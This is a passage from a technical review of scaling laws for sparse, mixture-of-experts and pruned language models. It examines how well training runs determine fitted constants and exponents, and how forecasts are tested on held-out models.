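They began by fitting the law of Abnar and colleagues separately to models with G = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each fit predicted its largest models well, with errors between 0.0002 and 0.0037 nats. But the constants differed substantially between the four fits, so one set could not describe them all. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added G to the interaction term:

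L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ G^η)

The interaction term is now a penalty for sparsity that shrinks as the model gets larger or its experts get finer. With the published constants and G = 1, doubling a model from 10 to 20 billion total parameters lowers the loss by 0.055 nats at 50% sparsity and by 0.067 nats at 98%. The sparser model gains more because it has a larger penalty to reduce.

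The joint law had a root-mean-square error of 0.0078 nats on the largest 10% of models by active parameters at each value of G, which were left out of the fit. This error is at least twice that of the separate fits but still small. The held-out models had the same four combinations of depth and width as the rest, all with an aspect ratio of 128, so the test covers larger models but not new shapes.

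### Constants that the runs do not fix

The fitted constants can be wrong even when the prediction error is small. Sarkar and colleagues restarted the solver from 400 new points and found a long, nearly flat ridge along which very different constants fit the runs almost equally well. They report that the runs determine only two of the eleven constants, the data exponent β and the split-factor exponent η.

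| Exponent | Applies to | Estimate | 95% interval | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Total parameters | 0.105 | 0.104 to 0.106 | No |
| β | Training tokens | 0.207 | 0.206 to 0.208 | Yes |
| λ | Sparsity alone | 0.125 | 0.119 to 0.138 | No |
| δ | Sparsity, in the interaction | 0.557 | 0.550 to 0.577 | No |
| γ | Total parameters, in the interaction | 0.170 | 0.167 to 0.174 | No |
| η | Split factor | 0.951 | 0.911 to 0.954 | Yes |

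The narrow intervals for the unidentified exponents are misleading. They come from a bootstrap that randomly flips the signs of the residuals and refits the law 500 times. Each refit started from the published solution, so the solver searched only near that solution and never moved far along the ridge.

With the size term alone, raising α from 0.105 to 0.15 and adjusting the coefficient a and the irreducible loss E to compensate changes the predictions by at most about 0.008 nats between 0.22 and 79 billion parameters. That is roughly the same as the error on the held-out models. At a trillion parameters, the two versions differ by 0.035 nats. In the full law, other constants can also compensate, so the fit constrains α even less. Readers therefore cannot use this α to determine how fast loss falls with total parameters in sparse models.

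β and η escape the ridge because tokens and the split factor each appear in only one place in the formula. Their values still depend on the formula being right. At matched size, sparsity and data, the measured loss fell as G rose to 4 but levelled off or rose slightly at G = 8, while the law predicts a continued fall. A precise η may therefore describe a curve of the wrong shape. The estimate of β has a different weakness: the larger combinations of depth and width generally trained on more tokens, so β may have absorbed some of the effect of the model's shape or active size.

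The constants in the sparsity term also mean little individually. Sarkar and colleagues have a positive λ, so sparsity adds a penalty that no amount of data or parameters can remove, whereas Abnar and colleagues fitted a negative λ to the same term, so sparsity lowers the loss even with unlimited data and parameters. The two studies define S differently and used different text, but an unidentified constant could also change this much without any real disagreement between the models.

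The laws differ on whether sparsity raises or lowers the size exponent. At a fixed sparsity, active and total parameters grow in proportion, so both counts have the same exponent apart from the effect of embeddings. In the law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, that exponent falls as the number of experts rises. In the law of Sarkar and colleagues, the two size terms together behave like a single power near any given size. For models with 10 billion total parameters and G = 1, the exponent of that power rises from 0.107 at 50% sparsity to 0.114 at 98%. One reason for the difference is that the first law has the same irreducible loss for all models, while in the second the loss that remains at infinite size can rise with sparsity.

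### Whether the best sparsity rises with scale

The studies answer this question under different constraints:

| Study | Held fixed | Best sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Compute | Most experts tested, at every budget |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Compute and memory | Fewer experts with more compute, more with more memory |
| Abnar and colleagues | Compute | Near 100%, at every budget |
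| Abnar and colleagues | Compute and total parameters | Higher for larger models, lower with more compute |
| Zhao and colleagues | Total parameters and tokens | Unused share of parameters rises from 57% at 20 billion to 80% at a trillion |
| Wan and colleagues | Compute, with 8 of 288 experts active | 94 to 96% of parameters unused, at every budget |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Compute | Highest tested, about 98% of parameters unused |
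| Sarkar and colleagues | GPUs and training time | 91.5 to 96.3% of parameters unused, with no steady trend |

An idle expert uses no compute, so the sparsest models unsurprisingly have the lowest loss when compute is the only constraint. These sweeps show that the best sparsity is at or above the highest level tested, but they do not determine its value. With the constants of Sarkar and colleagues and G = 4, the loss of a model with a billion active parameters would be lowest at about 99.4% sparsity. No run came close to that level, and the data do not determine most of the constants used to calculate it.

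In practice, idle experts take up memory, and the GPUs must exchange data to reach them. Sarkar and colleagues estimated that on 512 GPUs, the sparsest design they considered needed 1.7 times as long per useful operation as the least sparse. They combined such estimates with the loss law to choose the best model for a given number of GPUs and days. For 256 GPUs and 20 days, the predicted best model had 14.5 billion active parameters and 95.6% sparsity. Training it would take about 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the law.

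They also trained four of the recommended designs, with up to 250 billion total parameters, for more than 200 billion tokens each. The order of the measured speeds matched the prediction. At equal compute, the design with the finest experts had the lowest loss for most of the run. A faster design overtook it earlier when the comparison accounted for hardware time. The final differences in loss were no larger than the width of the smoothed loss curves, so they support the method only weakly. Another pair of runs, meant to isolate the effect of G, also differed in depth (40 layers versus 32).

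Learning-rate tuning could affect all these comparisons. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as the number of experts rises, to about 42% of the dense value at 32 experts, and that ignoring this harms the sparser models. Sarkar and colleagues set the learning rate from training compute alone and saw no remaining dependence on sparsity. The five example models that Zhao and colleagues list span a 16-fold range in total size but all have the same peak learning rate.

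The results for fixed memory and for fixed total size are compatible once compute and memory can both grow. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best number of experts is 16 for a budget of 10²¹ operations and 24 gigabytes of memory. It is still 16 with ten times the compute and 80 gigabytes, but at least 32 with another tenfold increase in compute and 640 gigabytes. The best sparsity therefore rises with scale only if memory grows fast enough relative to compute.

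## Sparse weights and activations compared with dense models

The mixture-of-experts laws with interaction terms differ on how sparsity changes the size exponent, and Sarkar and colleagues could not determine the effect from their runs. Models with sparse weights or activations allow a simpler comparison, because the dense model is the same network with nothing set to zero. Most studies that fit both sparse and dense models give them the same size exponent because the chosen formula allows only one.

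### Pruning during training

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, published the first scaling law for transformers with sparse weights. They trained each model densely for the first quarter of the run, gradually set its smallest weights to zero over the next half, and trained the remaining weights to the end. Sparsity S is the share of weights at zero, and N counts only the non-zero weights. The language experiments include 48 runs of T5 models, with 1.3 to 85 million non-zero weights, up to 65 billion tokens, and sparsities of 0, 50, 75 and 87.5%.

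On logarithmic axes, the curves of loss against N were nearly parallel at all four sparsity levels. Sparser models had lower losses for the same N, with diminishing gains, and longer training shifted all the curves in much the same way. Frantar and colleagues therefore kept the dense law's size exponent and data term, and let sparsity change only the coefficient:

L = (a_S(1 − S)^b_S + c_S)/N^b_N + (a_D/D)^b_D + c

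For T5, a_S = 16.8, b_S = 0.722, c_S = 45.0, b_N = 0.245, b_D = 0.203 and c = 0.651.

These constants give the dense equivalent of a sparse model. The coefficient of a dense model is 16.8 + 45.0 = 61.8. At 75% sparsity, 0.25^0.722 is 0.368, so the coefficient is 16.8 × 0.368 + 45.0 = 51.2, or 0.828 times the dense one. Having k times as many parameters multiplies a dense model's size term by k^(−0.245), so the two match when

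k = 0.828^(−1/0.245) ≈ 2.16

A model with 100 million non-zero weights at 75% sparsity performs like a dense model with 216 million weights, regardless of how much text it is trained on. However, its training starts with 400 million weights.

The nearly parallel curves are weaker evidence for a common exponent than they seem, because the plot doesn't measure the exponent directly. It subtracts 1 nat from each loss, although the fitted irreducible loss is 0.651, and it doesn't remove the data term. With the fitted constants, the curves for the shortest runs have slopes of about 0.21 instead of 0.245.

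A side experiment on pruning methods allows a rough check of the common exponent, 0.245. Raising sparsity from 50% to 87.5% lowered the loss by 0.150 nats at 1.3 million non-zero weights and by 0.050 nats at 42 million. With that exponent, the second reduction should be 43% of the first, or 0.064 nats. The measured reduction is 0.014 nats smaller, a difference small enough to be noise.

The multiplier depends on which weights are zero. GPUs can exploit sparsity more easily when it follows a regular pattern, such as one non-zero weight in every group of four. That pattern also has 75% sparsity, but its dense-equivalent size is only 1.62 times the non-zero count. For this figure, Frantar and colleagues refitted a_S, b_S and c_S on part of the grid and kept the exponents from the first fit, so the refit cannot show whether the pattern changes the exponents.

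### Average parameter count

Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, proposed a law with no sparsity term at all. They kept the additive law and replaced N with N̄, the average number of non-zero parameters over the training run:

L = E + A/N̄^α + B/D^β

For a dense model, N̄ equals N. Their derivation divides training into short stages, each with the same number of tokens:

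1. While the parameter count is fixed, loss falls as a power of the compute used so far, L = (A/C)^α.
2. A stage that uses a further ΔC of compute therefore lowers the loss by about αA^α C^(−α−1) ΔC.
3. ΔC is proportional to the number of parameters in that stage.
4. If C^(−α−1) is roughly constant, the total fall in loss is proportional to the sum of the parameter counts, and so to N̄.

The last step is doubtful. Jin and colleagues measured an exponent α of 0.203 for most of the run, so C^(−α−1) falls by a factor of 5.3 between the start of pruning, at 25% of the compute, and the end. The approximation is also unnecessary, because summing the stages exactly gives a loss of (A/C)^α, where C is the total compute, 6N̄D. The argument is therefore a good reason to use N̄ when calculating compute, but it doesn't produce separate terms for N̄ and D or determine their exponents.

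Jin and colleagues trained models that started with 58, 162 and 468 million parameters and ended at sparsities of 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80%. They trained each combination of size and sparsity for two lengths, more than 10 and more than 20 times the Chinchilla recommendation. One additive law fitted all 30 runs with an average error of 0.016 nats. The error was 0.007 nats for dense models and 0.03 nats at 60% sparsity.

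The paper also compared a model pruned from 1.14 billion parameters to 50% sparsity with a dense model of the same average size over training. By the end of training, the dense model had 34% more parameters than the pruned one. The final scores were 2.44 for the pruned model and 2.46 for the dense model. The paper calls these perplexities, but the values are plausible only as losses in nats.

Six runs at each sparsity level are too few to estimate separate exponents. The number of tokens also rises almost in proportion to the starting size, so the effects of size and data are hard to separate.

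### Does the average explain the multiplier?

The average-count rule can be applied to the pruning schedule that Frantar and colleagues used. It can also be applied to a more recent study where sparsity never changes during training. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, started from randomly chosen sparse networks and repeatedly replaced the smallest weights with new ones elsewhere, keeping the non-zero count constant. Their law for text without repetition is

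L = A((1 − S)^ε + PS^μ)/N^α + B/D^β + E

with ε = −0.010, P = −0.273, μ = 0.847 and α = β = 0.327. The next table gives dense equivalents as multiples of the final non-zero count. The columns for the average rule are calculated from the two schedules.

| Final sparsity | Gradual pruning, fitted law | Gradual pruning, average rule | Constant sparsity, fitted law | Constant sparsity, average rule |
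|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1 |
| 75% | 2.16 | 2.13 | 1.98 | 1 |
| 87.5% | 2.63 | 3.63 | 2.17 | 1 |

For gradual pruning, the rule is almost exact at 75% sparsity but overestimates the equivalent dense size at 87.5%, which is beyond the range that Jin and colleagues tested. The rule fails for constant sparsity, where it predicts that a model performs like a dense model of equal size, but a model that is 75% sparse throughout training performs like a dense model almost twice its size. This may be because the network uses many more connections over the course of training than it has at any one time. The average parameter count therefore works for moderate pruning from a dense start but isn't a general measure of a sparse model's size.

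Wu and colleagues write that sparsity doesn't change the exponents for the best allocation of compute. That follows from their formula, where sparsity appears only in the multiplier. Refits that left out one sparsity level at a time kept the same formula, so they don't test whether sparsity changes the exponents. The published values of α and β are identical to eight decimal places, so the fit must have tied them together.

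### Sparse activations

Activation sparsity leaves all the weights in place but skips some of them for each token. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, kept only the largest entries of the vector entering each matrix and set the others to zero. A zero entry makes the corresponding column of weights irrelevant for that token. They trained models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters and fitted

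L = E + (b + c exp(k/(1 − S)))/N^α

where N is the total parameter count and S the share of it left inactive. The constants are E = 1.86, b = 0.01, c = 1.89, k = 0.05 and α = 0.10. Dense and sparse models share all of them, and S changes only the multiplier. The amount of text was fixed, so E includes the data term, and the exponent of 0.10 isn't comparable with the 0.35 from the 2024 refit of the additive law.

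At 75% sparsity, the multiplier is 1.16 times its dense value. The equivalent dense model has 1.16^(−1/0.10) ≈ 0.22 times the total parameters, or about 0.9 times the active ones. The 0.9 is rough because the result is sensitive to rounding in such a small exponent, but it is far below the factor of two for sparse weights. For a given number of active parameters, loss is lowest when 1/(1 − S) is close to α/k, which is about 50% sparsity with the rounded constants. The paper gives 45.58%.

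*Q-Sparse* argues that α must be the same at every sparsity, but its argument does not rule out α falling as the sparsity S rises. The paper reasons that α cannot rise with S because a sparser model never has a lower loss than a dense model with the same total size, and that α cannot fall because a small change in S can cause only a small change in loss. However, if α fell smoothly as S rose, the loss would still change only slightly. The ratio of the sparse size term to the dense one would grow with N, but both terms would shrink towards zero, so the difference between the losses would stay small.

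### One multiplier for many formats

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, extended the same idea to sparse weights, sparse activations and quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits:

L = A/(Nρ)^α + B/D^β + E

N counts all weights, including zeros, and ρ is the representation's capacity, between 0 and 1. A dense model at full precision has ρ = 1. The factor of 2.16 that Frantar and colleagues found at 75% sparsity corresponds to a capacity of 2.16/4 = 0.54. The constants A, B, α, β and E are the same for all formats.

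Panferov and colleagues introduce a way to predict ρ without training. They compress random numbers from a normal distribution and measure the mean squared error, which is 0.07 when the half smallest in magnitude are set to zero and 0.28 when the smallest three quarters are. A curve with up to three fitted constants for each type of compression then converts this error into ρ. The capacity of a model with both sparse weights and sparse activations is close to the product of the two separate capacities.

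On sparse models, this law had a fitting error of 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the formula of Frantar and colleagues and 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ for a law with a freely fitted multiplier at each sparsity. This comparison tests the shape of the multiplier but does not test whether the size exponent varies, because all three formulas have a common exponent. The models had only 30 to 200 million parameters, and each was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so size and data always rose together.

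### Dense and mixture-of-experts models side by side

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws Across Model Architectures*, report separate exponents for dense and MoE models trained on the same dataset. The dense models had 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The MoE models had 200 million to 3 billion active parameters and eight experts, of which each token used three. N is the compute per token, excluding embeddings. The paper gives the exponents for the best allocation of compute, not α and β themselves:

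| Model type | Exponent for N, β/(α + β) | Exponent for tokens, α/(α + β) | Implied β/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.507 | 0.493 | 1.03 |
| MoE | 0.590 | 0.410 | 1.44 |

The MoE models could have a smaller size exponent, a larger data exponent, or both. The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues has both. Its allocation exponents for N are 0.52 for dense models and 0.58 for MoE models with eight experts, close to the values above. By contrast, in the theory of *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, MoE models have the same exponents as dense models when size is measured in active parameters.

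The difference of 0.083 has no published error bars, but it is more than four times the standard error of 0.018 that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for the same slope in dense models. However, the choice of models alone changed this slope by about 0.1 in the Gemstones comparison, and here the dense and MoE models cover different size ranges. The agreement with Ludziejewski and colleagues makes a real difference more likely, but these fits alone cannot establish it.

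The paper is also inconsistent about the exponents. Its unified law has a size term A/(N^α X^γ), where X is the number of experts and α is the same for every X, so dense and MoE models should have the same allocation exponents. The paper also reports that MoE models use data 16.37% more efficiently, but that number is exactly 0.590/0.507 − 1, so it restates the gap between the exponents and isn't a measured saving of data.

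### Three meanings of a shared exponent

A statement that sparse and dense models "share" an exponent can mean three different things:

- **The exponents are equal.** Separate fits give nearly the same value, with errors small enough to exclude any difference that would matter.
- **The data cannot tell them apart.** Separate fits may give different values, but the errors are too large to show that the difference is real.
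- **The formula makes them equal.** The law has only one size exponent, so every fit returns a common value, whether or not it is correct.

| Study | What sparsity changes | Claim about the size exponent that it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frantar and colleagues | Size coefficient | Equal by formula, with nearly parallel curves as partial support |
| Jin and colleagues | Parameter count, through its average | Equal by formula |
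| *Q-Sparse* | Size coefficient | Equal by formula |
| Panferov and colleagues | Effective parameter count | Equal by formula |
| Wu and colleagues | Size coefficient | Equal by formula |
| Wang and colleagues | Allocation exponents, fitted separately | Possibly different, but too uncertain to tell |

None of these studies establishes the first claim. A good fit to a formula with one exponent limits how much the exponents can differ, but the limit depends on which other parameters are also being fitted. For the T5 models at 75% sparsity, suppose each of the 12 runs has random scatter of 0.02 nats. If the irreducible loss and the data term are already known, the standard error of the size exponent is about 0.004, so a separate fit would detect a difference of 0.02 from the dense value. If the irreducible loss must also be estimated from those runs, the standard error rises to about 0.025,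 and the fit would not detect that difference.

The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that all sparsity levels share the same irreducible loss. If the irreducible loss can vary with sparsity, as in the law of Sarkar and colleagues, a small sweep can't distinguish a higher irreducible loss from a slower decrease in loss as model size grows. A direct test would be to fit a separate size exponent at each sparsity level, once with a shared irreducible loss and once without, and publish the intervals for both fits.

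## Re-analyses of how well the data fix an exponent

A change in the size exponent is hard to distinguish from a change in the irreducible loss, and not only in sparse models. Over a narrow range of sizes, adjusting the coefficient and the irreducible loss can compensate for a large error in the exponent, so a law can fit every run closely and still predict poorly.

The 2024 refit of the additive law gives an example. With unlimited data, it predicts a loss of 1.817 + 482/N^0.348. A law with an exponent of 0.25 gives almost the same losses between 100 million and a billion parameters if its coefficient is 100.2 and its irreducible loss is 1.605:

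| Parameters | Loss, α = 0.348 | Loss, α = 0.25 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 3.589 | 3.387 | −0.202 |
| 10⁸ | 2.613 | 2.607 | −0.006 |
| 3.2 × 10⁸ | 2.350 | 2.356 | +0.006 |
| 10⁹ | 2.174 | 2.168 | −0.006 |
| 10¹⁰ | 1.978 | 1.922 | −0.056 |
| 10¹¹ | 1.889 | 1.783 | −0.106 |

Within that tenfold range the two laws differ by at most 0.006 nats, less than the usual scatter of real runs around a fitted law. The wrong exponent becomes detectable over a wider range, from 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ parameters, where the laws differ by up to 0.06 nats even with the best choice of the other two constants.

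### Other fits that are at least as good

In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how far this freedom affects forecasts from four published sets of runs:

| Set | Runs | Training compute, operations |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, read from published figures | 123 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3, read from published figures | 133 | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² |
| Apple's models trained on the DCLM text collection | 149 | 10¹⁸ to 3.8 × 10²² |
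| Delphi, an open suite of models | 81 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ to 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

They fitted the additive law to each set in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fit at least as well, judged by the same fitting error. Among these, they looked for the laws predicting the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. Under the most pessimistic law, reaching a given loss takes 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic one, depending on the set.

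The ratios are so large partly because loss falls slowly at that scale. For the Chinchilla runs, 300 times the largest budget is 9 × 10²³ operations. From there, the 2024 refit predicts that 14 times as much compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 nats, and 146 times as much by about 0.09. Fits that differ by less than a tenth of a nat in predicted loss can therefore differ by a large factor in the compute they predict is needed to reach a given loss.

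Part of each range comes from the solver rather than the data. The standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and a poor standard fit loosens the threshold, so more alternative laws pass. The ranges generally narrowed when Mlodozeniec and Frei used more starting points. However, they found the extreme laws by local search, which can miss more extreme ones, so the true range for a given threshold is at least as wide as the one they found. The threshold also doesn't account for noise, which can make a law that is closer to the truth fit slightly worse than the standard one. The factors of 14 and 146 show how much the usual procedure leaves undetermined, but they are not confidence intervals.

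### What branch and bound certifies

Showing that a fit is 180% above the minimum requires a lower limit on the error of every possible fit. Branch and bound gets this limit from a change of variables. It replaces the coefficient A with P = A/N_min^α, the size term of the smallest model, and replaces α with r = e^(−α). The size term becomes

P r^(ln(N/N_min))

and the data term takes the same form. Raising E, P or r now never lowers the predicted loss of any run. In a box of constants, one corner therefore gives the lowest prediction for every run, and the opposite corner gives the highest.

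The three hypothetical models with losses of 3.80, 2.80 and 2.30 show how this can rule out a whole box. Suppose E is between 2.0 and 2.1, P between 1.8 and 2.0, and α between 0.30 and 0.35. The lowest prediction for the largest model, which is 100 times the size of the smallest, is 2.0 + 1.8 × 100^(−0.35) ≈ 2.36, so every law in the box overestimates the measured 2.30 by at least 0.06. Combining these minimum errors across all the runs gives the lower limit for the box. If that limit is too low to discard the box, the algorithm can split the box in half and calculate tighter limits. It stops when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

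The algorithm proves that the fit is within that tolerance of the best one in the search range. A variant bounds the predictions of all near-optimal fits. The computation required rises steeply with the number of constants. In the worst case, halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 8 for a law with three constants, 32 for five and 128 for seven. Certifying forecast ranges for the five-constant law would have taken more computation than was available, so the factors of 14 to 146 come from local search instead.

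Mlodozeniec and Frei certified a forecast range for a three-constant law, E + A/C^α, fitted to ten simulated losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations with 2% noise. Two laws whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12% gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss at 300 times the training range that differed by a factor of 75. All laws within 1% of the minimum error predicted a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10²³ operations.

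However, the simulated data came from a curve designed to be ambiguous, with an exponent of 0.474 below about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, 0.331 above that, and no irreducible loss. At 3 × 10²³ operations the true curve gives a loss of 0.045, far below the certified range. The certificate covers every near-optimal law of the chosen form, but it is valid only if that form is right. It is also calculated as if the measured losses were exact, although different random seeds would have produced different losses and a different range.

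### How one run's error moves a forecast

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work out how an error in one measurement affects a forecast. If the irreducible loss is known, subtracting it and taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line. With K runs at log sizes u_j, whose mean is ū, an error e in the log loss of run j moves the forecast at log size u* by h_j e, where

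h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/Σ(u_k − ū)²

For four models, each four times as large as the one before, the formula gives these values of h_j:

| Model with the error | Forecast at 4 times the largest size | Forecast at 256 times the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Second | 0 | −0.3 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Largest | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The fitted line pivots around the centre of the data, so the smallest and largest runs have the most influence on its slope. Any error in the slope has a larger effect the further the forecast extends. If the largest model's loss above the irreducible level is 1% too high, the forecast at 256 times its size is 1.9% too high. The same error in the smallest model makes the forecast 1.4% too low.

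Zhao and Ren (2026) note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that uncertainty grows with the distance of extrapolation even when the irreducible loss is fixed, and that estimating the irreducible loss adds more. Estimating it also changes how much each run affects the forecast. In the example with three models, adding 0.01 nats to the largest model's loss raises the forecast at 10¹¹ parameters by 0.027 nats. Adding the same amount to the middle model's loss lowers the forecast by 0.023 nats, and adding it to the smallest model's loss raises the forecast by 0.005 nats. The middle run now matters almost as much as the largest because it shows how much the curve bends. Raising the smallest model's loss would lower the forecast if the irreducible loss were fixed, but here it raises the forecast because the curve appears to flatten sooner, which increases the estimated irreducible loss.

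Small models are also the hardest to tune. When Lourie and colleagues chose training settings at random, 7.9% of models with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% of models with 134 million. With four configurations per size, they couldn't see a scaling law, and they needed 256 to estimate one accurately. A search that is too short tends to leave the measured loss too high, so these errors don't average out as random noise would.

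Even well-tuned runs can leave the irreducible loss uncertain. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to independent samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near the data, but their irreducible losses varied widely. This uncertainty affected a comparison of pre-norm transformers, which normalise the vector before each attention or feed-forward block, with post-norm transformers, which normalise it afterwards. Pre-norm was better at every size in the experiment. The fitted laws implied that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if each design had its own irreducible loss, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. Both versions predicted held-out models of 134 million parameters about equally well, so the results gave no clear reason to prefer either forecast.

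### Why architectural terms add uncertainty

The additive law has a further source of uncertainty because its size and data terms can offset each other. This is worst when every model trains on the same number of tokens per parameter, a common design that Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) examine in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2024 refit becomes

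L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 697/N^0.366

From 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ parameters, the last two terms each fall by about 80%, but their ratio changes by only about 8%. The runs therefore determine the sum of the two terms but hardly constrain how much each contributes. Kricheli and colleagues prove that as α and β approach each other, the confidence interval for A widens relative to the interval for the combined coefficient, at least in proportion to 1/|α − β|.

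Separate terms for depth and width create the same problem when all the models have similar shapes. Suppose that the size-related loss follows the inverse law, 416/m + 3.25/ℓ. If every model has an aspect ratio of 64, this equals both 624/m and 9.75/ℓ, so a law with only a width term and a law with only a depth term would both fit perfectly. The two laws give very different predictions for a model with 96 layers of width 768, which has as many parameters in its layers as one with 24 layers of width 1,536. The width law predicts a size-related loss of 0.81 nats, and the depth law predicts 0.10.

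Real sets of runs are less extreme, but partial overlap also increases standard errors. In a linear approximation, estimating the other constants multiplies the standard error of a given constant by 1/√(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the effects of the other constants can reproduce the effect of this one across the runs. At R² = 0.90 the factor is 3.2, as if the study had a tenth as many runs, and at 0.98 it is 7.1, as if it had a fiftieth. Adding a term can raise R² for the existing constants but never lower it, so for a given level of noise it cannot make their estimates more precise.

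According to Kricheli and colleagues, adding an interaction between size and data to a scaling law creates another combination of constants that the data determine poorly. Laws for sparse models have several such interaction terms, and the runs of Sarkar and colleagues determine only two of the eleven constants in their law. They write that determining the constants of the sparsity-only term and the sparsity exponent in the interaction would require runs at a sparsity near 99.9%, which their experiments did not include.

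### Designs that would separate the exponents

Varying model size and data independently reduces the overlap between their terms in the fitted formula. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models, with 5 to 77 million parameters, under two designs. One used 12 ratios of tokens to parameters, all between 1 and 5, and the other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 amounts of text. Fits to the grid predicted held-out runs better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, which covered 50 combinations of text, formula and number of passes through the data, each refitted with 30 random solver seeds. The grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, but refitting the same trained models with a new seed adds little independent evidence.

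On Wikipedia text, the first design implied that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.36, and the second, the grid, implied C^0.68. The grid's estimate is not clearly better, because its fitted irreducible loss fell to zero, the lowest value the solver allowed. In ten public sets of runs, many with larger models, grid designs won only about half the comparisons overall. They won 53 to 76% where they met the paper's threshold for a sufficient spread of ratios and the competing designs did not.

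Training runs at two widely separated ratios of tokens to parameters can be more useful than runs at many ratios close together. Kricheli and colleagues recommend splitting the runs evenly between two ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail their general test but pass a more exact calculation for their own model sizes.

An architecture study could cross depth with width in the same way. For example, combining 6, 24 and 96 layers with widths of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 gives nine shapes, with 19 million to 4.8 billion parameters in their layers and aspect ratios from 5 to 341. Depth and width are uncorrelated across these shapes, so a depth term can't absorb the effect of width. But varied shapes alone don't guarantee stable constants, as the shifting slopes from the Gemstones models show.

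Researchers can also choose each new run by how much it should improve the forecast. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps several plausible fits and picks the runs that should most reduce the uncertainty within and between them, taking into account the compute each run uses. The paper tests this method on 65 laws for eight kinds of problem. For mixture-of-experts models, a tenth of the compute budget gave an average R² (the share of the variation in loss that the law predicts) of 0.83 on high-compute held-out runs, compared with 0.81 from all the data. Fitting only the half of the runs that used the least compute gave 0.42, and fitting only the half that used the most gave 0.33, so this problem needed runs from both ends of the range.

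Training each model with several seeds measures how much of the remaining error is noise. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates a standard deviation of 0.0027 between seeds, and up to three times as much variability with high learning rates or small batches. If the noise were 0.02 nats, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated, averaging it down to 0.0027 would take about 55 runs of each model. Repeated runs also estimate the noise without assuming a formula, so if a law misses the averages over seeds by much more than their standard errors, the formula or the tuning is wrong, a problem that branch and bound cannot detect.

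Lourie and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a compute budget among model sizes, with many runs at the small end and most of the compute at the large end. In their example with four sizes, the second-smallest gets a single run because its error has no effect on a forecast one step ahead. The rule works for a straight line, but a study that must also estimate the irreducible loss needs accurate runs at intermediate sizes and careful tuning at the extremes. In the grid of nine shapes, a badly chosen learning rate for the 96-layer models would distort the depth exponent, and repeating those runs with new seeds would reproduce the error.

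## Predictions tested on models left out of the fit

A scaling law can predict loss well even when the training runs don't determine all of its constants, and developers mostly need the prediction. Recent studies therefore often leave some models out of the fit and report the prediction error on them. These are nearly always the largest models, and they have much the same shape as the rest. Tests on models with shapes unlike those in the fit are much rarer.

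### Larger models and longer runs

The most detailed tests of this kind are in *Skaling*, which researchers at Meta published in August 2026. Its law is

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, this is the additive law. Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula also has an outer power, but it fixes the data exponent inside the bracket at 1 and has no irreducible loss term.

When k is below 1, a larger model gains more from its size if it is trained on plenty of text. Suppose k = 0.41 and both terms in the bracket equal 1. Halving the size term then lowers the loss by 0.15. If the data term is 0.1 instead, the same halving lowers the loss by 0.23. Under the additive law, the two reductions would be equal.

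The main test used the Farseer models, which have 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The researchers grouped the runs by 14 ratios of tokens to parameters, held back the eight runs with the most compute at each ratio, and refitted every law to the others. The mean errors on the 112 held-out runs were:

| Law | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive law | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
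| Farseer law, nine constants | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Skaling law | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |
| Separate power law in compute for each ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |

The Skaling law's overall error is 3.9 times lower than the additive law's. The additive law does worst between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, which includes the Chinchilla recommendation. In that range, a plain power law in compute, fitted separately at each ratio of tokens to parameters, is slightly more accurate than the Skaling law. A developer who plans to use only one ratio in that range may not need a joint law.

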